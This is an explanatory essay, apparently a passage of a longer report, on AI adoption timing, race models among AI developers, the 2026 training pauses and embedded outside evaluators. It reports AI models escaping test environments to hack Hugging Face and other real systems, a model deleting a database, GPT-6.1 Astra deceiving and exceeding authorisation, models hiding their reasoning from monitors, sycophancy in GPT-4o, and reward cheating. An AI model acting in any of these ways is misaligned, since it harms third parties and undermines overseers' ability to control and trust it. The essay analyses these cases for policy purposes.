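The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, has independently checked Waymo's safety. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read crash descriptions and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had such crashes 68% less often than human drivers in the same areas and years. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives the institute's results by city, which the table compares with Waymo's own.

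| City | Fewer injury crashes (Waymo) | Fewer crashes worth reporting to police (IIHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% | 76% |
| Los Angeles | 65% | 71% |
| San Francisco | 90% | 35% |

The large gap between the two sources in San Francisco may come from their different definitions of a crash, the different periods they cover, or the estimate for human drivers. Waymo estimates that human drivers' injury crash rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, which makes its own cars look better in San Francisco. In both sources, Waymo's cars still crashed less often than human drivers.

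Waymo's recalls, which are mostly software updates, reflect less well on the company. In December 2025 it recalled its cars because some had driven past stopped school buses. In November 2026 the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, began to examine whether the repair had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

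Freeways caused similar trouble. Several cars drove past closed ramps into roadworks, which led to a recall in June (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). That autumn, three Waymo cars entered another closed construction area, near Burlingame. California banned the company from its freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said nobody was hurt near Burlingame. It then recalled all 4,488 of its cars for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

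Waymo's low crash rate doesn't show whether its cars are safe on freeways, because the company compares them with people driving on ordinary streets. Its experience supports RAND's view that cars can prevent injuries long before they are perfect. But it also casts doubt on the assumption that use reliably leads to improvement, since the company twice had to return to a fault it had tried to fix.

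### Losses first, gains later

Organisations that wait also delay *learning by doing*, the improvement that comes from practice. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build each aircraft fell by about 20% every time a factory doubled the total number it had built. By using AI, staff may learn which tasks to give it, how to check its answers and how to reorganise their work around it.

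This learning can make a firm look less productive at first, a pattern economists call the *productivity J-curve*. Suppose a company has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 of output a year, and it assigns ten of them to spend a year redesigning its procedures around AI instead of doing their normal work. Output falls from $10 million to $9 million that year, although the company is building something useful. If the new procedures then raise output to 5% above its original level, the company gains $500,000 a year and recovers its loss in two years.

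A rival that starts a year later loses $500,000 by the delay. If it can copy the new procedures for $400,000, it saves $600,000 and ends up $100,000 ahead. If it has to work everything out for itself, it gains nothing by waiting.

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* looks for a J-curve in the profits of large American companies from 2016 to 2025. The researchers had an AI model read each company's annual reports and score its use of AI from 1 (none) to 5 (deep integration). The table covers companies outside the technology sector and shows the difference in profit margin, in percentage points, between those that use AI and those that use little or none. An asterisk marks differences unlikely to be due to chance.

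| Use of AI | Allowing for the year | Allowing for the sector and year |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring | −1.7 | −1.6 |
| In some products or processes | −2.7* | −1.7 |
| In production, with financial goals | +2.4 | +3.2 |
| Deeply integrated | +12.6* | +15.0* |

The early losses are weak evidence because they could be due to chance once the researchers compare companies in the same sector and year. Outside technology, the gains among companies with deep integration are large but come from only 19 companies. Technology companies with deep integration gained less, about 5 points in the first comparison and 2.6 in the second, and had no clear early dip.

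The scoring may also exaggerate the benefits of deep adoption. A company scores 5 only if its annual report presents AI as a core part of its strategy and financial performance. A company whose ambitious AI project had failed would be unlikely to describe it that way, so the top group is skewed towards successes, much like the early leaders in Golder and Tellis's study.

The researchers caution that profitable companies may simply be better able to afford AI. If AI had made staff much more productive, they would expect a difference in revenue per employee, but they found no clear difference. They also measured how deeply companies used AI rather than when companies adopted it, so their results can't show that early adopters did better than late ones. The study does cite 2025 research by McElheran and others, in which AI adoption reduced productivity before raising it.

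Some uses of AI raise productivity without much of a dip first. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer service agents at a company that gave them AI-suggested replies. The agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced gained the most. They could ignore bad suggestions, so the company could benefit before it knew exactly how often the AI was wrong. Waiting for a precise failure rate would have meant losing those gains for little extra safety.

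### When waiting is worth it

The severity of a failure matters only in comparison with what people would use instead. Self-driving cars can kill people, but so can human drivers, so delaying a car that is safer than they are leads to more deaths. Delaying thalidomide also did some harm, because its main alternatives, barbiturates, could kill people who took too many, but that harm was small compared with the thousands of deaths and lifelong disabilities that thalidomide caused.

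Whether an organisation can reverse its decision depends partly on how soon it would notice a failure. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases a day and gets 1% of them wrong. An owner who notices after ten days has 100 wrong decisions to correct, and one who notices after a year has 3,650. Thalidomide was on sale in West Germany for four years before doctors identified the danger, partly because the harm appeared only months after a woman took the drug. Waymo could take its cars off freeways within days of a visible mistake. Rejecting a good job applicant is less serious than a crash, but an AI system could keep doing it for years before anyone noticed.

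Waiting for others to learn helps an organisation only if their experience applies to it. Thalidomide was the same drug in every country, and metal fatigue could threaten any pressurised aircraft. Two firms that use the same AI model may learn less from each other, because they give it different instructions and data and use it with different customers. Hospitals that used Epic's sepsis model, for example, needed very different alert thresholds. Waiting also helps only if failures become public, as the cause of the Comet crashes did.

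Finally, waiting pays off only if a latecomer can catch up. Most adopters can, since a hospital that declines an AI system this year can usually buy a better one next year. A developer that already leads its market has more to lose from a pause. ARF, an advertising research organisation, summarises work by Golder, Irwin and Mitra on 125 product categories. Half of the leading brands lost their lead within periods of 12 to 52 years, and those that lost it almost never regained it.

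Whether waiting pays off can differ between uses of the same system. Waymo has a long record of fewer injuries than human drivers on city streets, so withdrawing its cars there would probably cause harm. But its cars have repeatedly entered roadworks on freeways, where a pause makes passengers' journeys slower and gives the company time to test its repairs.

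## Can AI developers hold back a model when rivals may not?

If an airline waits while a rival deploys an unreliable chatbot, the chatbot's failures mostly hurt the rival. Waiting may not protect the companies that develop the most advanced AI models in the same way. If one company's model attacked computer systems around the world, its competitors would suffer too, including any that had held back their own models. Economists disagree about whether competitors in this position would ever stop, mainly because they assume different things about how a rival would respond.

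### Disasters that waiting does not avoid

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each decides once how much care to take. Being careful slows a team down, the fastest team wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. The danger can grow with the number of teams and with how much each would hate to see another win. It also grows when teams know more about each other's abilities, since a team that knows a rival is close behind cuts its safety work to stay ahead.

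Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which he revised in 2026, studies two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any mental task a person can. Deploying costs *I*, and the system is safe with probability π. A safe system is worth *V* in total, of which the slower rival gets a share, *S*. An unsafe one causes a disaster that costs each rival *D*. The expected payoffs are:

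Going first: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Going second: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from the disaster, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a firm compares them. Going first is better once *V* exceeds *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)π], however large the disaster would be.

Suppose deploying costs 100, the system has a 60% chance of being safe, the winner takes everything, and a disaster would cost each rival 500. Going first is then better than going second once a safe system is worth 167, but deployment doesn't break even until it is worth 500. Between those values, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", each firm deploys at an expected loss because it expects to lose more by going second. If a safe system is worth 400, going first loses 60 on average and going second loses 200. If the disaster would cost 5,000, the break-even value rises to 3,500, but firms still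 have reason to race from 167.

The race also cuts short the research that would make the system safer. In Tan's model, the chance of safety rises with the time spent on research, but by less each year. If researchers remove 30% of the remaining risk a year, compounded continuously, it takes about three years to reach a 60% chance of safety and nearly eight to reach 90%.

A developer that thinks it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. Suppose it thinks it has a 60% chance of building a safe system and its rival has a 50% chance. Letting the rival go first then adds 50 to the expected harm, so the minimum value at which the developer would deploy its system falls from 167 to 83. If the harm from a disaster were 1,000, that minimum would fall to zero, and the developer would deploy even a worthless system to keep its rival from deploying one. Tan argues that the heads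 of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified their speed in roughly this way. He also doubts that a smaller accident would slow the race, because it would only make everyone expect a worse disaster, and the added harm cancels out as before.

Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. One is a penalty that falls only on the firm that deploys an unsafe system. In the example, a penalty of 500 would raise the threshold value for deployment to 500, so no firm would deploy at an expected loss. A penalty of 1,000 would raise it to 833, where the expected gain also covers the harm to the rival. Tan therefore concludes that the penalty should be twice one firm's loss from the disaster.

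No company could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, as Tan acknowledges, and after the worst disasters nobody would be alive to collect the penalty. He suggests that developers deposit money in advance and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. In his formula, by contrast, a firm pays the penalty only if its system proves unsafe. Requiring a certificate deters unsafe deployment only if certifiers can recognise an unsafe system, and there may be no affordable test that reveals rare failures. Deposits seem more useful for serious but survivable accidents, where the sums are smaller and a penalty below the ideal would still make firms more careful.

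The other proposal is to share the gains. If the slower firm received 40% of the value of a safe system, firms in the example would again wait until such a system was worth 833. If a disaster were ten times as costly, the share would have to be nearly 49%, and at 50% no firm would gain by going first. Tan has in mind a "windfall clause", under which developers promise in advance to share extraordinary profits.

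Tan's assumption that the winner takes everything describes today's market for AI models poorly, though it may suit a contest for military dominance. A developer that releases a model a few months after its rival can still sell it to millions of people. When the slower firm keeps a large share of the market, firms are under much less pressure to deploy at a loss.

### When one firm's stop can lead to another's

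Tan compares going first only with going second, but both firms could also hold back. In the example where a safe system is worth 400, a firm that is certain its rival will hold back should do the same, since going first loses 60 and holding back loses nothing. If the rival has a probability *q* of deploying anyway, holding back loses 200*q* on average, so deploying is better only if *q* is above 30%.

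If the disaster would cause a loss of 5,000, deploying is better only if *q* is above 93%. A larger disaster therefore deters a firm unless it is almost certain that its rival will deploy. Tan in effect sets *q* at 100%, because he argues that the race has already begun. He contrasts this with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which rivals who have not yet started can keep to a safe pace if the loss from the disaster would exceed the gain from going first.

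In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that can react to each other's decisions. Both improve their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. Pushing the most advanced technology further risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and the risk disappears once both have stopped.

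Suppose one firm has already stopped. The other should stop when:

*G* ≤ λ

Here *G* is the percentage by which another month of progress would raise all the firm's future profits, and λ is the risk that a disaster in that month would destroy them all. The firm therefore only has to compare the two percentages.

For example, suppose a month of progress would raise a firm's profits by 4% if its rival stood still. The risk starts at 1% a month and rises by half a percentage point each month. After six months the risk reaches 4%, so a firm whose rival has stopped would stop too. Each firm can work out in advance that if it stops in the sixth month, its rival will see this and follow, so neither gains by going further. The race therefore ends by the sixth month. It may still last longer than research by a firm with no rival. If such a firm would gain only 3% from a month of progress, it would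 stop after four months.

This result holds only if each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped and is sure that the other is rational. If a rival takes a year to notice, the firm that stops first loses a year of progress while the danger continues. Fudenberg and Koh show that when detection is slow enough, both firms may race until a disaster occurs. When detection is fast enough, both always stop eventually, but each would prefer to stop second. They may then develop the technology too far, by an amount at most roughly proportional to the average delay in detection.

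Distrust can have the same effect if each firm thinks the other might be a fanatic that will never stop. If trust is low, the race always ends in disaster. If trust is middling, the firms may stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race for ever. Faster detection can backfire when trust is middling, because each firm then loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped.

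Trust is also harder to achieve when there are more competitors. If a developer has five rivals and each has an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance that at least one deploys is 41%. That is above the 30% at which deploying became the better choice in the earlier example.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down, pause and start again. In the model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster can happen only while the most advanced AI is beyond what that research can handle. Suppose two firms' profits would grow by 20% a year if they raced, and safety research advances at half their top speed. Slowing to the pace of safety research would cut their profit growth to 10% a year. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, both firms are better off slowing down together when that risk is above 10% a year.

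Even then, firms may not slow down. When the risk is low and each firm bases its speed on the current state of the technology, racing is the only stable outcome. At moderate risk, racing and slowing down are both stable, so the outcome depends on what the firms expect each other to do. Racing stops being stable only when the risk is high. Faster safety research makes restraint easier, but even research that nearly keeps up with AI does not by itself rule out a race.

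Restraint is harder when firms can hide their best models. A firm that secretly breaks an understanding to go slowly can build a lead before its rival notices, and the lead grows the longer the firm can hide its progress. In this part of the model, a hidden system creates no danger until the firm deploys it. That is too optimistic, because AI models have already attacked other companies' computers during tests before release.

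More information can therefore speed up a race or end it, depending on when it arrives and what it is about. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams learn how capable their rivals are but can't respond to what those rivals later do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can see a rival stop and then stop too. But they consider only their own lost profits, so even a race that ends voluntarily may end too late for everyone else.

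### Promises with an exception for rivals

Developers have sometimes released models early because of a rival. Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to the public in February 2023, and The New York Times later reported that a Microsoft executive had told colleagues it would be a fatal error to worry about "things that can be fixed later". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, the day before Microsoft presented Bing. An advertisement for Bard contained a false claim about a space telescope, and the value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day. Google released Bard in March even though, according to Bloomberg, one employee who tested it had called it "a pathological liar".

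Neither company seems to have gained much from those few weeks. Bing's share of web searches rose by less than one percentage point in the following year, according to the web traffic tracker StatCounter. Google later caught up with better models.

Developers can release a model too hastily even without pressure from a rival. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in a way that made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, so the company went ahead. Managers gave the trial results more weight than the testers' concern, which nobody had measured. The quick withdrawal limited the harm but couldn't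 undo any bad decisions that the flattery had encouraged.

That same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. The new version allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision, and check that relaxing the safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

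Anthropic once promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, but later dropped the promise. In its revised policy, quoted by PC Gamer, it argues that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Like Tan, Anthropic assumes that rivals would go ahead regardless.

A conditional policy can support restraint as well as weaken it. In Fudenberg and Koh's second model, the threat of a future race can give firms a reason to go slowly now. OpenAI's exception could work this way, since it applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system. A policy based on what rivals would probably do gives them no such reason, because they lose nothing by acting as predicted.

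In June 2026 Anthropic called for the world to have a way to slow or pause AI development together, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic's main worry was detecting companies that carried on while others paused. It warned that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", and that any such company could take the lead (Quartz, 2026).

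The following month, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for slowing down automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and it explained that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It is good evidence that many insiders want to be able to slow down. But signing it required little of the signatories' employers, and it doesn't show what any company would give up.

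### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records, and on 30 July Anthropic reported three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The UK AI Security Institute reported another case on 4 August.

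Both companies paused some of their *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training where a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The table draws on OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The table also includes a freeze at Anthropic that began before the incidents.

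| Company | Work affected | Length | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to the tasks its models train on | About a month from April | Over |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Over |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run | Until 28 August | Still on hold |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks | Mostly resumed |

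Three of the four pauses were over or mostly over before the public heard of them, so a rival had little chance to respond by stopping too, unless the companies told each other privately. The exception was the pause in OpenAI's largest run, which the company announced on 18 August and ended ten days later. Both companies paused in the same summer, but both had just discovered similar accidents, so the timing doesn't show that one pause led to another. There is better evidence of influence between the companies in Anthropic's decision to look for accidents of its own, which OpenAI's disclosure prompted.

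The pauses disrupted work at both companies. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work from April, and stopped developing most new features. Neither company published an estimate of the revenue it lost.

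Anthropic's freeze in April is stronger evidence of voluntary restraint than the pauses in the summer, because no public accident had forced it. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of its training tasks for problems such as rewarding cheating, and fixed them before using them again. But faulty tasks also produce worse models, so Anthropic had commercial reasons to repair them.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost much ground to rivals by pausing. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in a coming model, Astra. OpenAI released the model less than four weeks later (*Safety overview*, 2026). According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), the company described Astra as better than Anthropic's most advanced models and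 at first limited it to businesses so that they could fix weaknesses in their software.

OpenAI learned from the delay that Astra never tried to break into forbidden systems in tests based on the Hugging Face attack, while its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried 56% of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards. This is reassuring, but a model that passed 100 tests, for example, could still fail up to 3% of the time. Tests can also miss the problem altogether. Anthropic concedes that its checks before release did not reveal misbehaviour as severe as its models showed that summer.

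In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) describes the two companies as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers leave. She quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who called the pauses a good first step but wanted slowdowns to be predictable and verifiable by outsiders. His objection matches the theory, since a firm that stops without warning, for a length of time only it knows, gives its rivals little reason to rely on its restraint.

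### The model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI went further in September, when it cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than the previous model on two tests, one of whether it kept to what users had authorised and one of whether it reported its own actions honestly.

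OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent case of a developer measuring a model's reliability and then not releasing it. OpenAI abandoned the project after a bad result, which Adner and Levinthal doubted organisations would do. It also gave up a product that people expected to be much better at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

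But OpenAI probably lost little by the cancellation. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, only a week before the cancellation, so it had new products to sell. Customers also waited only weeks for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026).

OpenAI also had a selfish reason to cancel the launch. A company that sells access to an AI agent loses customers if the agent deceives them or exceeds its instructions, as PocketOS's agent did when it deleted a database. Such a loss falls on the developer alone, so it works like Tan's penalty. Suppose again that deploying costs 100 and the system has a 60% chance of being safe. By Tan's formula, a developer that expected to lose 250 in business if its system proved unsafe would wait to deploy until a safe system was worth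 333 instead of 167. OpenAI's decision shows that a developer can hold back a model whose faults would hurt its own sales, but it leaves open whether one would hold back a model that sold well and might contribute to a disaster for everyone.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. The same managers could have lowered their standards, and might be more tempted to if a rival had just released something better.

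### Restraint, advantage or show?

Amodei defends slowing down in two essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), he argues that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable group of AI agents that behaved like those in the Hugging Face attack could do catastrophic damage. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic committed to only the first step of his plan, which is to let outside evaluators work inside the company. In the other steps, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states.

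The division fits Fudenberg and Koh's theory, since outside evaluators could help rivals check that a company has slowed down. It also means that the only commitment Anthropic made alone was the one that would not slow it down in the race.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejects a full pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes principles for legislation, including limits on speed, and describes how a careful company can influence its rivals. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies soon become more interested in the practice. If so, competition for staff can encourage caution even when being cautious loses customers.

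Amodei concedes that this influence is stronger when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He is therefore relying on the belief that his own company is the safer one to lead, the same belief that made Tan's firms race harder. It may be true of one company, but each company has a reason to believe it about itself, even though they can't all be the most careful.

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that would protect them from competition. Fudenberg and Koh cite several who warn that government intervention could mainly preserve the profits of established firms. They can afford rules that a newcomer can't. If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and half of revenue for one that earns $100 million.

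Whether a rule protects the leaders depends on its form, though. A limit that applies only to the most advanced models slows the leaders and lets others catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's version of a paced race, a firm that is behind always develops at full speed. A leading company that mainly wanted to protect its position would do better to ask for costly licences for everyone, or for a freeze that kept every company in its current place. The critics are therefore right to judge each proposal by its details. But a self-interested motive doesn't make the danger less real. *Pacing the Frontier* also has signatories from smaller companies, including the chief scientist of Thinking Machines.

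The record of 2026 best fits a modest kind of restraint. OpenAI probably would not have kept its largest run on hold or cancelled a flagship product if the pauses had been only for show. Yet the known delays lasted weeks or a few months, and most followed an accident or a fault that customers would also have disliked. None of them shows a company knowingly giving up its lead to avoid a shared disaster. Tan's theory predicts that no company would do so, but so does Fudenberg and Koh's if rivals can't see each other stop.

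### Models that stay inside the company

Developers may face a harder test of whether they can hold back a model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be safely released. The report draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some of them think the problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees fear that executives will put profit first.

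Mills's two dozen sources are anonymous, and they are too few to show what most of the companies' employees think. The researchers who worry most may also be the most willing to talk to a journalist. But these people can see failures that outsiders can't. They told her that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. If that is right, a test that finds no problems is weaker evidence that a model is reliable, because the model may behave differently when its input looks like a test.

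An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that Anthropic might hold back a model even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

One proposal is to keep the most powerful models inside the companies and sell only some of what they can do. That would keep dangerous abilities away from criminals, but it would not stop the race, because the companies could still use the models to develop better ones. Internal models can also do harm. Models being tested internally carried out the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Rivals would also find it harder to tell how far ahead a company was, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, longer concealment makes mutual restraint harder to sustain.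 A company that kept its best model private would need to let others verify what the model could do and whether the company was still training the next one.

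## How could failure rates be learned and shared before wide adoption?

Outsiders can learn how often an AI system fails only if somebody pays to test it, and organisations acting separately will pay for too few tests. Suppose 50 hospitals are considering the same system, and each would pay $10,000 for a good estimate of its failure rate. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 2,500 hours of checking, or $125,000 at $50 an hour. The estimate would be worth $500,000 to the hospitals together, but no single hospital would pay $125,000 for it.

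Economists call such a result a *public good*, because any number of hospitals can use it and it is hard to keep from those that didn't pay. If 50 hospitals split the cost of the test, each would pay $2,500, but each would prefer that the other 49 pay. An agreement that takes effect only if at least 40 hospitals sign, at $3,125 each, would reduce this temptation, because a hospital that refused to sign might end up with no test.

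A vendor could test its system once and spread the cost over all its customers, but it gains by hiding bad results. If buyers can tell whether a silent vendor has tested, they should in theory treat its silence as bad news, which would push every vendor with a decent result to publish it. A vendor can also test repeatedly and publish only the best result. If a poor system has a 20% chance of passing a test, it has an 89% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests. Medical researchers limit such selective reporting by registering trials before they start.

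Some software licences forbid customers from publishing their own test results. Programmers call these terms DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests in the 1980s made Oracle's database look slow.

### Releasing a system in stages

An adopter can limit the harm of learning from real use by starting with a few users. Suppose an airline has 5,000 customer conversations a day. It would accept a chatbot that seriously misleads one customer in 100,000, but not one that misleads one in 5,000. First, staff check 300 replies before sending them. The airline then gives the chatbot 1% of its customers for 60 days, 10% for another 60, and finally all of them. Before starting, it decides how many serious failures would end each stage. The last two columns give a chatbot's chance of failing each stage it reaches.

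| Stage | Customers exposed | Failures that end the stage | Good chatbot (1 in 100,000) | Bad chatbot (1 in 5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff check replies | 0 | 1 | 0.3% | 6% |
| 1% of customers | 3,000 | 1 | 3% | 45% |
| 10% of customers | 30,000 | 2 | 4% | 98% |
| All customers | 300,000 | 8 | 1% | Almost 100% |

The bad chatbot would usually pass the staff check, but 99% of the time the airline would withdraw it before the last stage, after it had misled at most two customers. If the airline launched it to everyone at once, the chatbot would mislead about one customer a day. The good chatbot would pass all four stages 92% of the time. The limit has to rise with the number of customers, because even the good chatbot would on average mislead three of the last 300,000 customers.

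These figures assume that the airline notices every failure immediately. If it takes 30 days to notice them, the bad chatbot would mislead about three more customers during that delay in the third stage, and about 30 more in the last. If the airline never notices half of the failures, the chance of stopping the chatbot in the third stage falls from 98% to 80%.

The airline pays for a staged release, and the early customers bear a risk they probably didn't know about. Usually only the airline and its vendor see the results.

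Testers can find some failures sooner by concentrating on difficult cases. Pan and colleagues recommend adapting engineers' *accelerated testing*, which for AI can mean feeding the system misleading data or injecting errors. In the earlier example, 5% of customers put two questions in one message, and the chatbot failed on one in 100 of these messages. Testing 300 of them would reveal three failures on average, as many as testing 6,000 randomly chosen conversations. But testers can do this only for problems they have thought of, and can work out the overall failure rate only if they know how common each problem is.

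### Shared pilots and regulatory sandboxes

Ten hospitals that each try a system on 3,000 patients can collect as much evidence as one hospital that tries it on 30,000, in a tenth of the time. They share the cost of the pilot and can also see at which hospitals the system works badly. The study of Epic's sepsis models at four health systems showed how much the right alert threshold varied, but it came years after hospitals had adopted the original model, and a shared pilot could have shown this variation before they did.

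Members need to see the results for each site as well as the total. If the system never fails at nine hospitals but fails on one patient in 300 at the tenth, the combined rate is 1 in 3,000, which doesn't match the actual rate at any of the ten.

A *regulatory sandbox* is a programme in which a regulator supervises trials of new products, often with some rules relaxed. The European Union's AI Act calls for every member state to have at least one for AI. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith won't be fined for breaking the Act during the trial, but it must still compensate anyone it harms. Taxpayers pay most of the cost of supervision, and small companies normally take part for free.

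At the end of a sandbox trial, the regulator writes a report but can publish it only if the company agrees. Companies with bad results have little reason to agree, so the published reports will probably make the systems look better than they are. The trials also tend to be small, which makes them better for finding legal problems and common faults than rare failures.

### Evaluators from outside the company

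Outsiders can learn a lot from a short test of a model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In nine of 43 runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations. With so few runs, the true rate could be between about 10% and 36%, but even 10% would be alarming. The institute had left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards, so the rate for ordinary customers would differ. The people affected had not agreed to take part, so a test with access to real systems needs the same care as a deployment.

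Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in this proposal because it does such work.

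In October 2026 Anthropic gave this kind of access to METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of the arrangements, using Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) and the evaluators' own accounts, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

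| Evaluator | Length | What it examines | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing | Risks from Anthropic's models | Anthropic can't veto a report but can require some redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar faults | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models used only inside the company |

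OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

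OpenAI's limits on what its evaluators can publish would matter most if an evaluator found something serious. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't tell the public what it finds. It can give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which bar it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions, so readers would at least know that something was missing.

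### What METR could establish

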